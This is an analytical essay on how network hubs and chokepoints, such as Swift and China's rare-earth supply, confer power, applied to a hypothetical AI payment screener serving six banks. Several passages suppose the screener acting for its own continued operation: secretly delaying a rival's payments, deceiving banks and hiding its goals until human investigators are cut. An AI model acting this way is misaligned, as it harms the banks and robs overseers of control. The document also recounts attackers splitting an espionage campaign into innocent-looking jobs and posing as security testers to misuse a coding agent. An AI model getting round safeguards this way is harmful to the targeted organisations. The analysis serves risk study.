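# Network Position and Chokepoints as Sources of Power for Embedded AI Systems

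## What is power from network position, and who would hold it when an AI system sits at a hub?

Positional power is influence that an actor has because of where it sits in a network, rather than because of its skill, wealth or force. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in the United States. Those firms still had reason to obey because so much of the world's finance runs through American institutions. The political scientists Farrell and Newman open their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence* with this case. They argue that older theories, which looked at the size of a country's market or how much one country needed another, could not fully explain it.

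AI models have begun to occupy similar positions. An embedded AI system is a model that runs as a working part of an organisation or infrastructure that others rely on, and some of these systems already check payments for many banks at once. Such a position might also confer power, but it is far from obvious who would hold it.

### Nodes, ties, hubs and chokepoints

A network consists of nodes and ties. A node is an actor or location, such as a bank or a computer that routes internet traffic. A tie is a connection between two nodes that carries money, information or some other form of influence. A node's degree is the number of ties it has, and a hub is a node with a far higher degree than most.

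In a hypothetical payment network, six banks, A to F, use one AI system to screen payments for fraud. Each bank sends the system the details of every payment it is about to make or accept, and within a second the system releases the payment, holds it, or passes it to a human investigator. In a diagram of this network, the system is the hub, and a spoke connects it to each bank. Banks A and B also settle some business directly with each other, so a line joins them too.

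The screener has degree six, A and B have degree two, and the other four banks have degree one. To compare networks of different sizes, analysts divide each node's degree by the largest number of neighbours it could have, which is N − 1 in a network of N nodes. The screener then scores 1, A and B about 0.33, and the rest about 0.17.

Degree measures how many connections a node has, but not how often it lies between other nodes. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure called betweenness, which reflects how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. The six banks make fifteen pairs. A and B have a direct line, but the other fourteen pairs can reach each other only through the screener, so its betweenness is 14. A node that lies on every path between two parties is a critical node for them, so the screener is critical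 for those fourteen pairs.

A chokepoint is a hub or supplier that users cannot quickly or cheaply avoid, and not every hub is one. Suppose all six banks also keep a live connection to a second screener that works just as well. The first screener still has six ties and may still handle nearly all the traffic. But each of the fourteen pairs now has two equally short routes, so the first screener's betweenness drops to 7. A bank that gets poor treatment can switch the same afternoon.

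A spare route may also have too little capacity to help much. If the second screener can handle only a tenth of the volume, most payments are still stuck. Abeltino and colleagues discuss a flow-based version of betweenness, in which the weakest tie on a path limits how much the path can carry. Even that version leaves out replacement time, which is how long a dependent party needs to find or build a workable substitute. A screener that the banks could replace in a day can have the same score as one that would take them two years to replace.

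### From trade dependence to hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman gave an early and influential account of dependence as a source of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He was thinking of Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. If a small country sells half its exports to a large one, and those goods are only a small share of the large country's imports, only the small country has reason to fear a threat to stop trading. Hirschman called this the influence effect. He also described a supply effect, through which trade strengthens a country by bringing in what it needs. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect in today's stockpiling of rare earths. He notes that international financial markets, which were inactive when Hirschman wrote, are now a major arena for this kind of pressure.

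A buyer is dependent in Hirschman's sense when it has few substitutes for what it buys, and someone other than the supplier can gain power from that dependence. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) describe a "dependency" logic in which a good is strategic when it is essential, has few substitutes, and comes from a supply so concentrated that an adversary could cut it off. Their example is nitrate, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War and imported from Chile, the world's principal supplier, until the British naval blockade stopped the shipments. Although Chile supplied the nitrate, Britain had the leverage over Germany because its navy controlled the shipping route.

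Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, widened the idea in the 1980s by contrasting relational power with structural power. Relational power is A's ability to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Strange defined structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*) and traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Whoever has it changes the range of choices open to others without seeming to push them towards any one. Oil was one of her examples. In the 1950s, host governments were free to expel foreign oil companies, but most could not afford to lose the royalties, which were much larger than any other income available to them.

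A payment screener could have this sort of influence without anyone making a demand. If it tends to hold payments to small charities that work in war zones, banks will start refusing those charities as customers to avoid the trouble.

Farrell and Newman build on Strange but tie structural power to networks with a few very well-connected hubs. They argue that businesses seeking profit and efficiency have built global finance and the internet this way. States with political authority over the hubs can then watch what passes through them (the panopticon effect) or deny others the use of them (the chokepoint effect). Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodity markets, which have many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, complains that public commentary now calls nearly everything weaponized, and points out that fears of China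 exploiting its central place in medical supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic proved exaggerated. A central position is a possible source of power, but showing that an actor can use it effectively requires separate evidence.

### Size, dependence and skill

Three other sources of power are easy to confuse with position, and the six banks help to pull them apart.

The first is market size, which lets a country threaten to close its market or a large bank threaten to take its business elsewhere. Suppose C is by far the largest of the six. The company behind the screener might have a hundred employees and a tiny fraction of C's revenue, but its system could still stall C's payments. As Abeltino and colleagues point out, measures such as degree and betweenness depend only on the pattern of ties, not on wealth, size or authority. By these measures the screener is the centre of the network,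 even though C could buy the company that makes it.

Dependence between two parties is easier to escape. If C relies on one vendor for its accounting software, the vendor can pressure it, but C can look for another vendor without any other bank having to act. But even if C drops the screener and checks its own payments, the screener still checks C's transfers to D, because D uses it for incoming money. C escapes the screener only if D and the other banks drop it too. Drezner makes the general point that a party has more ways out of a two-party relationship than out of a network that spans the whole system.

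Power from position also differs from capability, which is what an actor can do by its own skill wherever it is placed, such as planning, persuading, hacking or inventing. If one copy of the screening model sits at the centre of the six banks and an identical copy runs on a researcher's computer with no outside connections, the two are equally capable, but only the first can delay anybody's wages. Replacing the isolated copy with a much better model would not change this unless somebody connected the new model, or it was capable enough to gain a position by breaking into a network itself.

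Outside the thought experiment, position and capability reinforce each other. A system with access to the traffic of many banks has data that no single bank has, which can make it better at its job.

### Real systems near the hub

Swift, the messaging service banks use to send one another payment instructions, is one of Farrell and Newman's main examples of a hub. Swift (2024) announced an AI fraud-detection service, available from January 2025, that uses pseudonymised data from the billions of transactions crossing its network each year. The service extends an existing one that many small and medium-sized institutions use.

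In Singapore, the state is at the centre. The central bank is testing AI scam detection with five banks, the police and the government's technology agency, according to MLex's *Singapore central bank pilots cross-bank AI to detect scams earlier* (2026). A consultant told The Business Times that pooled data allows models to find patterns "invisible to any one institution acting alone". The trial is temporary, and the partners will delete the data when it ends, but PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026) reported in November that a study for a shared detection system is due in 2027.

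The American firm FIS (2026), which supplies banks with their core software, announced in May that it was working with the AI company Anthropic to build an agent for money-laundering investigations. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be among the first users, and FIS planned to release the agent more widely in the second half of the year. The agent gathers evidence and ranks cases, and a human investigator reviews them.

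All three are some way from the wheel with a single centre. Swift's screening adds to a service banks already had, Singapore's is a trial, and the FIS agent advises people who can overrule it. Large banks also have a good outside option (the best result a party can get if it refuses a deal or loses a supplier). JPMorgan has built a single model of its own for fraud detection and two related jobs, and it improved card fraud detection by up to 85.5%, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026). If a shared screener ever becomes a chokepoint, the banks that cannot afford to build their own model will probably be affected first.

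### Three possible holders

The phrase "AI gaining power" conflates three possible holders of power in such a setting: the AI system itself, the provider (the company that trains, hosts or sells access to the model) and the state with authority over the provider. Any of the three could be the only one to gain leverage from a given hub.

Suppose the government orders the provider to hold every payment by bank F, whose home country is under sanctions. The provider obeys because the law requires it to. It loses F's fees and perhaps the trust of other foreign customers, and the screener runs with one more rule. All the leverage here belongs to the state. In Farrell and Newman's account of financial messaging, the United States and its allies, when they agree, can likewise force the hub to hand over information and to cut others off.

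If no law allows the government to order a cut-off, it cannot use the screener to block F, even though it still has jurisdiction over the provider. Farrell and Newman find a gap of this kind on the internet, where American institutions could make hub companies supply information but could not make them shut other states out. The provider may still be in a strong position for commercial reasons. If the banks would need a year to replace the screener, the provider can double the price when their contracts come up for renewal. Neither the government nor the model, which is only the product being sold, gains anything from that.

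The AI system itself would hold this power only if it used its position for ends that neither the provider nor the banks had set. In a hypothetical case, a flaw in training leaves the screener with a tendency to protect its own continued operation, and it secretly delays payments to a firm building a rival product. While neither the provider nor the government knows, the system holds the leverage, and the company that nominally controls it is among those being misled. Such power would be fragile, because once somebody compares the held payments with the fraud records, the provider can restore last month's version. A provider can overcharge openly for years, but the screener keeps its influence only while nobody notices the delays, or while nobody can do without it during the repair.

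A screener that holds the wrong payments by mistake may do just as much damage, but it is odd to call that power. Guzzini (1993), a theorist of international relations, proposed using "power" only for agents, individual or collective, and "governance" for effects that no particular agent brings about. In his terms, a faulty screener has effects but no power. The AI system counts as a possible third holder only if it pursues aims with some consistency, and a map of the network can't show whether it does.

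The provider may also be more than one company. In the FIS project, O'Donoghue reports, FIS contributes the banking infrastructure, transaction data and compliance systems, while Anthropic contributes its Claude models. If FIS could put another developer's model behind the same agent without the banks objecting, FIS would hold the position and Anthropic would be one supplier among several. If the banks' procedures came to depend on how Claude in particular behaves, some of the leverage would move to Anthropic. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, proposes that a technology becomes infrastructure when others organise their practices around it, need access to it to take part, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. The framework is conceptual and not yet supported by data, but this test can be applied separately to the model, the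 software around it and the network underneath, and the answers may differ.

### How much power is in question

Writers on AI risk have mostly worried about capability. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its standard name, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. In the usual story, one AI system becomes so much better than its rivals at research, persuasion or hacking that nobody can resist it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, because the dominant party might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

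Bostrom's definition includes technological "and other" advantages, so it does not rule out an advantage that comes from placement. But the literature on hubs describes a more modest kind of power. Drezner defines weaponized interdependence as the use of a network position to gain a bargaining advantage within "a contained system", and a bargaining advantage in payments is far short of control of the world. Outcomes between the two range from a screener that can extract a higher fee to one whose withdrawal no government could withstand. It is unclear how far along that range an AI system could get if it were no more capable than its rivals but sat where they could not avoid it.

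## How does control of a hub let a state observe others or cut them off?

Farrell and Newman name the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a building in which a few people at the centre can watch everyone else. To use this effect, a state needs physical access to a hub or legal jurisdiction over it. They define the chokepoint effect as the capacity to "limit or penalize use of hubs by third parties", so a state can use a chokepoint without cutting anybody off, for example by fining banks that handle a sanctioned country's payments.

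Both effects are older than computers. Before the First World War, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, so its military planners could tell where strategic goods were going. It also had a near monopoly on the communications that trade relied on, which it planned to use to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded to Britain's hold on undersea cables by working on wireless.

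A state can copy messages for years without the senders noticing, and the copying does not stop later messages from being sent. A bank that loses its connection notices almost at once, and so do other banks that fear being next. All of them then have a reason to look for another route, as Germany did. Cutting off a bank also reduces what the state can observe, because that bank no longer sends messages through the hub.

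### How Swift became a hub

In the early 1970s, banks sent payment instructions abroad by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built a replacement called MARTI and hoped other banks would adopt it. European banks and the company's American competitors worried about depending on a rival's system, so they built a shared one, Swift. According to Swift's *Our story*, 239 banks from 15 countries founded the cooperative in 1973.

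SWIFT started in 1977 with 518 institutions in 22 countries. By the end of the 1980s it had more than 2,800, which sent nearly 300 million messages a year. Farrell and Newman report some 11,000 institutions and more than 6.5 billion messages a year by 2016. Their figure for 1977, about 3,000 messages, is probably an error, since it would mean only about six per institution. Vault's *Swift*, a short company profile, gives 10 million messages in less than a year.

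Regulation helped Swift grow. After Swift refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission ruled in 1997 that Swift had a monopolistic position and must open its network. More institutions then joined and came to depend on it. By the turn of the millennium, nearly all major financial institutions used Swift.

### Reading the messages

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked Swift for access to its records in 1992. Swift refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that the authorities should ask the banks. Swift held this position until the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the US Treasury began subpoenaing its data. Swift could not easily resist because it kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury searched the data in secret until The New York Times revealed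 the programme in June 2006.

The Treasury continued to get Swift messages after the program was exposed. At the start of 2010, Swift began keeping messages between European institutions in Europe, so the Treasury needed European consent to go on getting them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement and approved a revised one that July. The Treasury still could not see some payments. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains that the company does not archive the files banks use for standard euro payments, so it cannot provide them.

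European governments also came to rely on the searches. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report* (2022) counts 508 requests from European authorities in the three years to November 2021. The Treasury's answers contained 47,845 leads, although 202 of the requests produced nothing. These figures show that investigators wanted the data, but a lead may not help an investigation, and the Commission drew heavily on information from the Treasury. The US Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Fact Sheet* (2019) credits the programme with saving lives. According to Farrell and Newman, European leaders quietly approved of the programme so long as the United States shared what it found.

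### Cutting off Iran and Russia

The chokepoint effect appeared later. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, publicly accused Swift of helping Iran pay for its nuclear programme. Within days a US Senate committee backed a provision that would let the government punish Swift. On 15 March the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) banned companies from supplying financial messaging to listed Iranian institutions, and Swift (2012) announced the same day that it would comply. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reported that the step affected about 30 banks and that Swift's chief executive called it "extraordinary and unprecedented".

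Iran's central bank and its other major banks lost access to the main channel for international payments. Restoring access became one of Iran's priorities in the nuclear talks, and the banks reconnected under the 2015 agreement. In *SWIFT Sanctions*, a memo for a think tank that favours pressure on Iran, Dubowitz (2018) writes that the cut-off was widely seen as one of the most powerful sanctions of the period. That is plausible, but Iran faced many other sanctions at the time, and nobody can say how much this one contributed to the 2015 deal. Farrell and Newman call their case histories only a "plausibility probe".

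When the United States left the agreement in 2018, the European Union opposed using Swift against Iran again. Swift disconnected key Iranian institutions anyway, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. European politicians began to discuss building their own payment channels. In Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020), Newman contrasted this episode with the consultation before the 2015 deal and warned that allies treated this way might not support the United States when it needed them.

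Russia was a much larger target. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union barred seven Russian banks from Swift on 12 March and three more, including Sberbank, the country's largest, on 14 June. In 2016 these ten banks had handled about a third of Russia's exports by value and about a quarter of its imports. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei used records of individual Russian trade transactions to estimate the effects of both rounds of bans and of Western banks' departure from Russia.

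| Event in 2022 | Russian imports from the West | Russian exports to the West |
|---|---|---|
| First Swift cut-off | −24.2% | −18.9% |
| Second Swift cut-off (further fall) | −36.7% | −17.3% |
| Withdrawal of Western banks | −48.8% | −22.5% |

The biggest falls came after Western banks left, the one event that governments had generally not ordered. The banks left because of public pressure, their own view of the risks, or conscience, and many Russian firms had used no other bank. So a company's decision to refuse service can hurt at least as much as a state's.

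Trade with the rest of the world held up better. After the first cut-off, exports to Russia fell by 24.0% from the European Union and 53.1% from the United States, but by only 4.59% from China. Jiao and Wei find that firms got around the sanctions partly by paying in other currencies, especially the renminbi. They also find some evidence that firms tied to the banks in the second round cut back before the ban took effect, so a public threat can affect trade before it is carried out. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, call the overall effect of the financial sanctions "somewhat muted" because Russia had been preparing alternatives since 2014.

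The same three economists point out that if a threat is strong enough, the target gives in and nobody carries it out. Threats had already failed against Iran and Russia, so those cases may understate what a chokepoint can do.

### What an AI provider can see

An AI provider is in a position like Swift's when many organisations send their work through its servers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest public example. In mid-September 2025, the company detected that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored was using Claude Code, its coding agent, for espionage. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

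The attackers had written software that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to separate Claude sessions. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

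Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days it traced the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It used both effects, first observing the group and then denying it service.

Anthropic's view is limited. The cover story worked long enough for the campaign to start, and Anthropic cannot see what the same people do with other companies' models. It is also the only source on how well its detection worked, and no company can count the campaigns it missed. Attackers are harder to detect when they use a legitimate customer's identity, as in one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), where criminals used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

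Still, a provider can learn things from many accounts that no single conversation would reveal. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users stood out by how they organised AI agents rather than by technical skill. Its September 2026 report also describes a group linked to Russian espionage and identifies more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, many of them in Ukraine. An intelligence service would normally have to work hard to get such a list, but Anthropic could compile it because the group used its services. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

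The Claude sessions in the 2025 campaign had no such overview. The attackers' software tracked the whole operation and carried information from one session to the next without including the operation's purpose. A deployed copy of a model has access only to its own inputs, unless somebody gives it a shared memory or other copies' logs.

How much the six banks' payment screener can observe depends on how it is set up. If all six banks send payments to one system with a common database, that system can connect a transfer from C to D with one from D to A. If each bank runs its own copy on its own computers and shares no logs, no copy has information from more than one bank, even though all six are the same model. The provider may not be able to see payments across the banks either, just as Swift cannot search euro payment files that it never archived.

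### Refusal, delay and worse answers

A state can cut others off before an AI model is built. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, applies Farrell and Newman's two effects to the materials and equipment needed for AI. In these supply chains, a country with a near monopoly on refining can withhold an export licence.

In June 2026, a US government order cut users off from a finished AI service. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The models returned on 1 July, according to a Lawfare article of October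 2026. Swift had been able to disconnect only a list of named Iranian banks, but the US order also cut off American customers, which might make a state hesitate to repeat it.

A provider can also act against a customer less openly, by putting it at the back of the queue when computing power is short. The customer can measure the delay but may not be able to tell whether the shortage is real. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists allocating scarce capacity among the powers of AI firms, along with changing interfaces and declining customers.

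Lower quality is even harder to pin down. Suppose the screener normally holds 1% of legitimate payments by mistake, and somebody raises this rate to 1.5% for bank F alone. If F knows its usual rate, a standard statistical test needs only about 3,500 legitimate payments to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If F is a large bank, it might make that many in a few minutes, so it would soon know something had changed.

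Finding out why is harder. The provider may have updated the model, or criminals may have started imitating F's customers. F could rule out some of these explanations by comparing its records with those of the other five banks, but only the provider holds all six banks' records. F can at least count errors, whereas a ministry that uses AI to draft legal advice would struggle to measure how much worse the drafts had become. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that a state may keep formal authority over such systems while lacking the technical capacity to verify them.

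Secretly degraded service is therefore an exception to the rule that denial is visible. Like observation, it can go on for a long time, and the victim may never look for another supplier. But it is a poor way to bargain, because a customer that does not know it is being punished has no reason to give in. It is better suited to sabotage. There does not seem to be a documented case of a provider using it to gain leverage over a customer, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because it is hard to detect.

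### Where the comparison with Swift fails

Swift tells one bank that another wants to pay it, and the banks make the payment themselves. According to a white paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, a bank excluded from Swift can fall back on email or encrypted telegrams, though this is very cumbersome. The fallback works because the bank's staff still know whom to pay and how much. An AI system, however, often does part of the bank's work, such as investigating a suspicious payment and writing up the case. If a bank has let its investigators go and then loses access to the system, it cannot use email to replace that work.

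An AI service may be easier to leave in another respect. A bank needs Swift because thousands of other institutions use it, and a rival network with no members would be useless however well it worked. Many uses of AI don't depend on who else uses the same service. A company that loses its coding assistant can switch to another model without its trading partners having to switch too, and may lose only some quality and a few weeks adjusting. The fraud screener is closer to Swift, since its value depends partly on data from all six banks.

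A system that writes and decides can also interpret what it handles and change the content before passing it on, which is a different power from watching or blocking. The Treasury needed its own analysts to search Swift's records, whereas a model at a hub could in principle read the traffic as it arrives and pick out what matters. Anthropic's investigators already used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage case, but they set the task and decided which accounts to ban.

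## What besides the position itself is needed to use it?

Farrell and Newman set two conditions for a state to use a hub. The state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over it, and its domestic institutions and norms must let officials use that jurisdiction to collect information or cut others off. Few states have such jurisdiction, because most hubs of the world economy are in the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China.

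Jurisdiction alone is not enough. Swift is headquartered near Brussels, so the European Union has clear jurisdiction over it. But the EU has no equivalent of the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs American sanctions, and it has controlled Swift only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions and the United States pushed them. European privacy laws also limit the data that internet companies may collect and store, which makes it harder for governments to use those companies for surveillance. Such rules tend to last because citizens fear that their own government will use any new power against them.

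### The internet: watching without cutting off

Farrell and Newman test the institutional condition on the internet. Its designers meant it to have no centre, so that traffic could go around any blockage, but it became centralised. About 300 cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and by one estimate, 70% of the world's web traffic passed through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia. A few American companies also came to dominate search, social media and online shopping.

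The United States had the legal authority it needed to collect data from these hubs. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called this "a home game for us". Under the PRISM programme, the government could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. It also required telecommunications companies such as AT&T to help it copy large amounts of traffic from the internet's main lines.

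The United States had no comparable law for cutting other states off. In the 1990s the government had chosen to let internet companies largely regulate themselves, which left it with few ways to make them exclude anyone. During the 2009 protests in Iran, an American official asked Twitter to postpone a technical shutdown because protesters were thought to be using the service. Even that request was controversial, and officials did not publicly repeat it. The United States therefore had the panopticon effect without the chokepoint effect, as Farrell and Newman's theory predicts.

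The test isn't clean, though, because successive administrations also believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American companies, and they wrote exceptions into their sanctions so that technology firms could keep serving Iranians. A government that doesn't want to cut anyone off has little reason to pass laws to do so. Farrell and Newman give both explanations, and one case isn't enough to tell how much each mattered. Such a legal gap can also close. By June 2026, export-control law was enough for Washington to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models.

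### China's rare earths: the law catches up

China dominated the supply of rare earths for years before it had a good way to use that dominance. Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as the magnets of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. By the 1990s, Japan and the United States depended on China for more than 90% of their supply. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) describes how American production fell almost to zero in the early 2000s, while China's rose above 80,000 tons a year.

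The Chinese government used industrial policy. It encouraged exports with a tax rebate from 1985, then abolished the rebate, added export duties and tightened quotas to keep more rare earths for Chinese manufacturers. But its control over the industry was loose. China had more than 2,000 mines, many of them illegal or dangerous, and *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly* (Beattie, 2015) describes exporters dodging their own government's quotas with tricks they had used against foreign trade barriers.

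On 7 September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Two weeks later, Japanese companies began to report that rare-earth shipments had stopped. In a Japanese government survey, all 31 responding firms that traded in rare earths reported difficulties, such as new paperwork they could not complete or goods stuck at customs. The Chinese government denied there was an embargo, and its commerce minister suggested that exporters might be holding back shipments out of patriotism.

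Some scholars doubt that there was an embargo. In July, China had cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%, and monthly trade statistics seem to show no separate disruption in the autumn. Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, reply that monthly figures are too coarse to reveal a stoppage of days or weeks, and that they combine cheap metals with valuable ones. Traders also expected the quotas not to run out before late October. Wang and colleagues conclude that officials improvised an embargo around an issue the two countries had just been negotiating. That seems the likelier account, although the firms in the survey were answering their own government during a crisis.

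Japan released the captain on 25 September, but companies kept reporting delays until mid-November. China gained nothing in the larger dispute over the islands, which Japan effectively nationalised in 2012. In 2014, the World Trade Organization (WTO) rejected China's environmental justification for its export restrictions.

China then built a proper legal system for export controls. An Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and detailed regulations on goods with both civilian and military uses followed in December 2024. On 4 April 2025 the government began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) that exports fell sharply in April and May, some carmakers cut production or temporarily closed factories,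 and European prices rose to as much as six times the Chinese level.

In October the Ministry of Commerce went much further with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before exporting certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. Under the notice, the ministry would in principle refuse applications for foreign military users. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* calls this the first practical use of an article in the new regulations that extends Chinese controls abroad. The IEA estimates in *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* that full enforcement could put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk.

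China paused the October rules for a year soon after they began, after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. In November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing rules remain in force, as the newsletter Global Rift reports in *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

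A government cannot offer to pause an embargo that it denies imposing, so the published rules gave China something to trade. China's share of the world market for the most common type of rare-earth magnet also rose from about 50% to 94% in two decades, which probably explains part of the difference between 2010 and 2025. Legal authority made the pressure easier to sustain, adjust and extend to foreign companies, but if Wang and colleagues are right about 2010, China did real harm that year with only informal instructions to exporters.

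### What an AI system would need instead

Jurisdiction and institutions matter to a state because of what they let it do. An AI model has no territory or legislature, but an AI system could in principle do the same things by other means. It would need permission to act at the hub and enough freedom that nobody simply reversed its actions. To bargain, it would also need a way to make credible demands and to receive and keep any concessions. Finally, it would need to be disposed to do these things, and American restraint over the internet suggests that even states are not always so disposed.

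For the payment screener that serves six banks, the three possible holders of power compare as follows.

| Condition | Provider | State | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to act at the hub | Can change the rules or disconnect a bank, within its contracts | Can give the provider orders, if a law allows it | Can release, hold or refer individual payments |
| Freedom from being overruled | Limited by courts and regulators | Limited by its own courts and legislature | Very little: banks can release payments, and the provider can replace the model |
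| A way to state demands and be believed | Contract negotiations | Laws, public notices and diplomats | None by design |
| A way to receive and keep concessions | Fees and enforceable contracts | Fines, treaties and changes of policy | No property, but could benefit from continued use or wider access |
| A disposition to use the position | Usually, for profit | Depends on the government | None intended, though training might produce one |

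The model's permissions are narrow, but they let it hold a payment without asking anyone. The government needs a law before it can order the same thing. The banks might also widen these permissions for ordinary reasons, such as letting the model freeze whole accounts to stop criminals sooner. Nobody would intend to give it power over the banks, but it could then do more damage. Similarly, Wang and colleagues think China's export limits began as industrial policy and that officials only later used them against Japan.

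How easily the banks can overrule the model depends partly on how many investigators they have. Suppose the six banks send ten million payments a day, the screener holds 1% of them, and one investigator can review 200 cases a day. The banks then need 500 investigators to check every held payment. If the screener starts holding 3%, they need 1,500, and they probably can't hire another thousand within a week. They could still switch the screener off and accept more fraud for a few days, or the provider could restore an earlier version. The model can get its way only if the banks find those remedies worse than the delays.

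Stating a demand would be harder still. Bank F could not learn from a held payment what it would have to do to get better treatment. If the model could write notes to investigators, it might write that F's payments would resume once F dropped its plan to switch suppliers. F's staff would probably suspect a fault or a hacker and call the provider. They would also have little reason to believe that giving in would help, because the screener cannot promise anything about how next month's version will behave. The Chinese government, by contrast, can publish a suspension and then extend it.

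A model cannot own money or sign a contract, so if the banks agree to pay more, the provider gets the money. Some concessions don't require a bank account. If F postpones its switch, for example, the screener keeps running, but F can revive the plan as soon as its payments are moving again. An actor that cannot enforce an agreement does better to ask for something the other side can't take back. Japan could hardly detain the captain again once he had gone home, but it could still nationalise the islands, and did so two years later.

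As for disposition, a provider will usually want higher fees, and governments differ in what they want. The screener would need an aim beyond sorting payments, and that aim would have to last from one payment to the next. A system that runs for weeks and keeps notes on its dealings with each bank could wait for F's answer, but a model that judges each payment with no memory of the last could not, even if it had a reason to.

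### Could it simply act in secret?

An AI system might not need legal authority if it can act covertly. States have sometimes acted covertly without such authority. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States ran a surveillance programme called STELLARWIND that government lawyers eventually found to be illegal. It also tapped data flowing between Google's sites in different countries without the company's knowledge. The screener already sees the payments, so it needs no legal authority to learn from them. It can also delay a company's wages without announcing the delay, and it might gain permissions that nobody granted by breaking into other systems.

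But a screener acting covertly can't bargain openly, so it would be mostly limited to the direct effects of holding and releasing payments. It could starve a small company of cash, but it could not offer F faster payments in return for a longer contract. It might still influence F by deception. If it held a burst of payments just before the planned switch, F's managers could conclude that fraud was rising and that this was a bad time to change suppliers, as long as they didn't know the real reason for the holds.

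China did not acknowledge a rare-earth embargo in 2010, so Japan found it hard to respond through the WTO, as Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010) noted. But Japan knew what China wanted. The French research institute Ifri recounts that Premier Wen Jiabao had threatened "unspecified action" unless Japan released the captain. A government can deny a threat and still benefit from it if the target can guess who is behind it and what would make it stop.

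The six banks have no reason to guess that their screener has goals of its own. If they suspected that it did, they would probably remove it unless they could not manage without it. The system might therefore hide its goals until the banks had let most of their investigators go, and only then make its demands. This would work only if the banks kept trusting the system while they cut their staff.

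## Why do networks form hubs, and what happens when one fails?

Many network hubs grew without anyone designing them. The best-known explanation comes from *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), by the physicists Barabási and Albert.

### How popularity builds hubs

Barabási and Albert's model adds one node at a time. Each new node forms a fixed number of ties to existing nodes, and its chance of picking a particular node is proportional to the number of ties that node already has, a rule they called preferential attachment. If one fraud screener serves six banks and a rival serves two, the next bank has a 75% chance of joining the larger one. If it does, the chance for the bank after that rises to about 78%.

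Nodes that join early gain the most ties. If each new node forms m ties on arrival, a node that joined at step s has about m√(t/s) ties by step t. With m = 2, the 100th node has about 20 ties when the 10,000th arrives, while the 2,500th has only 4. The share of nodes with k ties settles at 2m²/k³, so nodes with twice as many ties are eight times as rare. This decline is slow enough that, with m = 2, about one node in 100 has at least 20 ties, compared with about one in 100 million if the same number of ties were placed between nodes at random.

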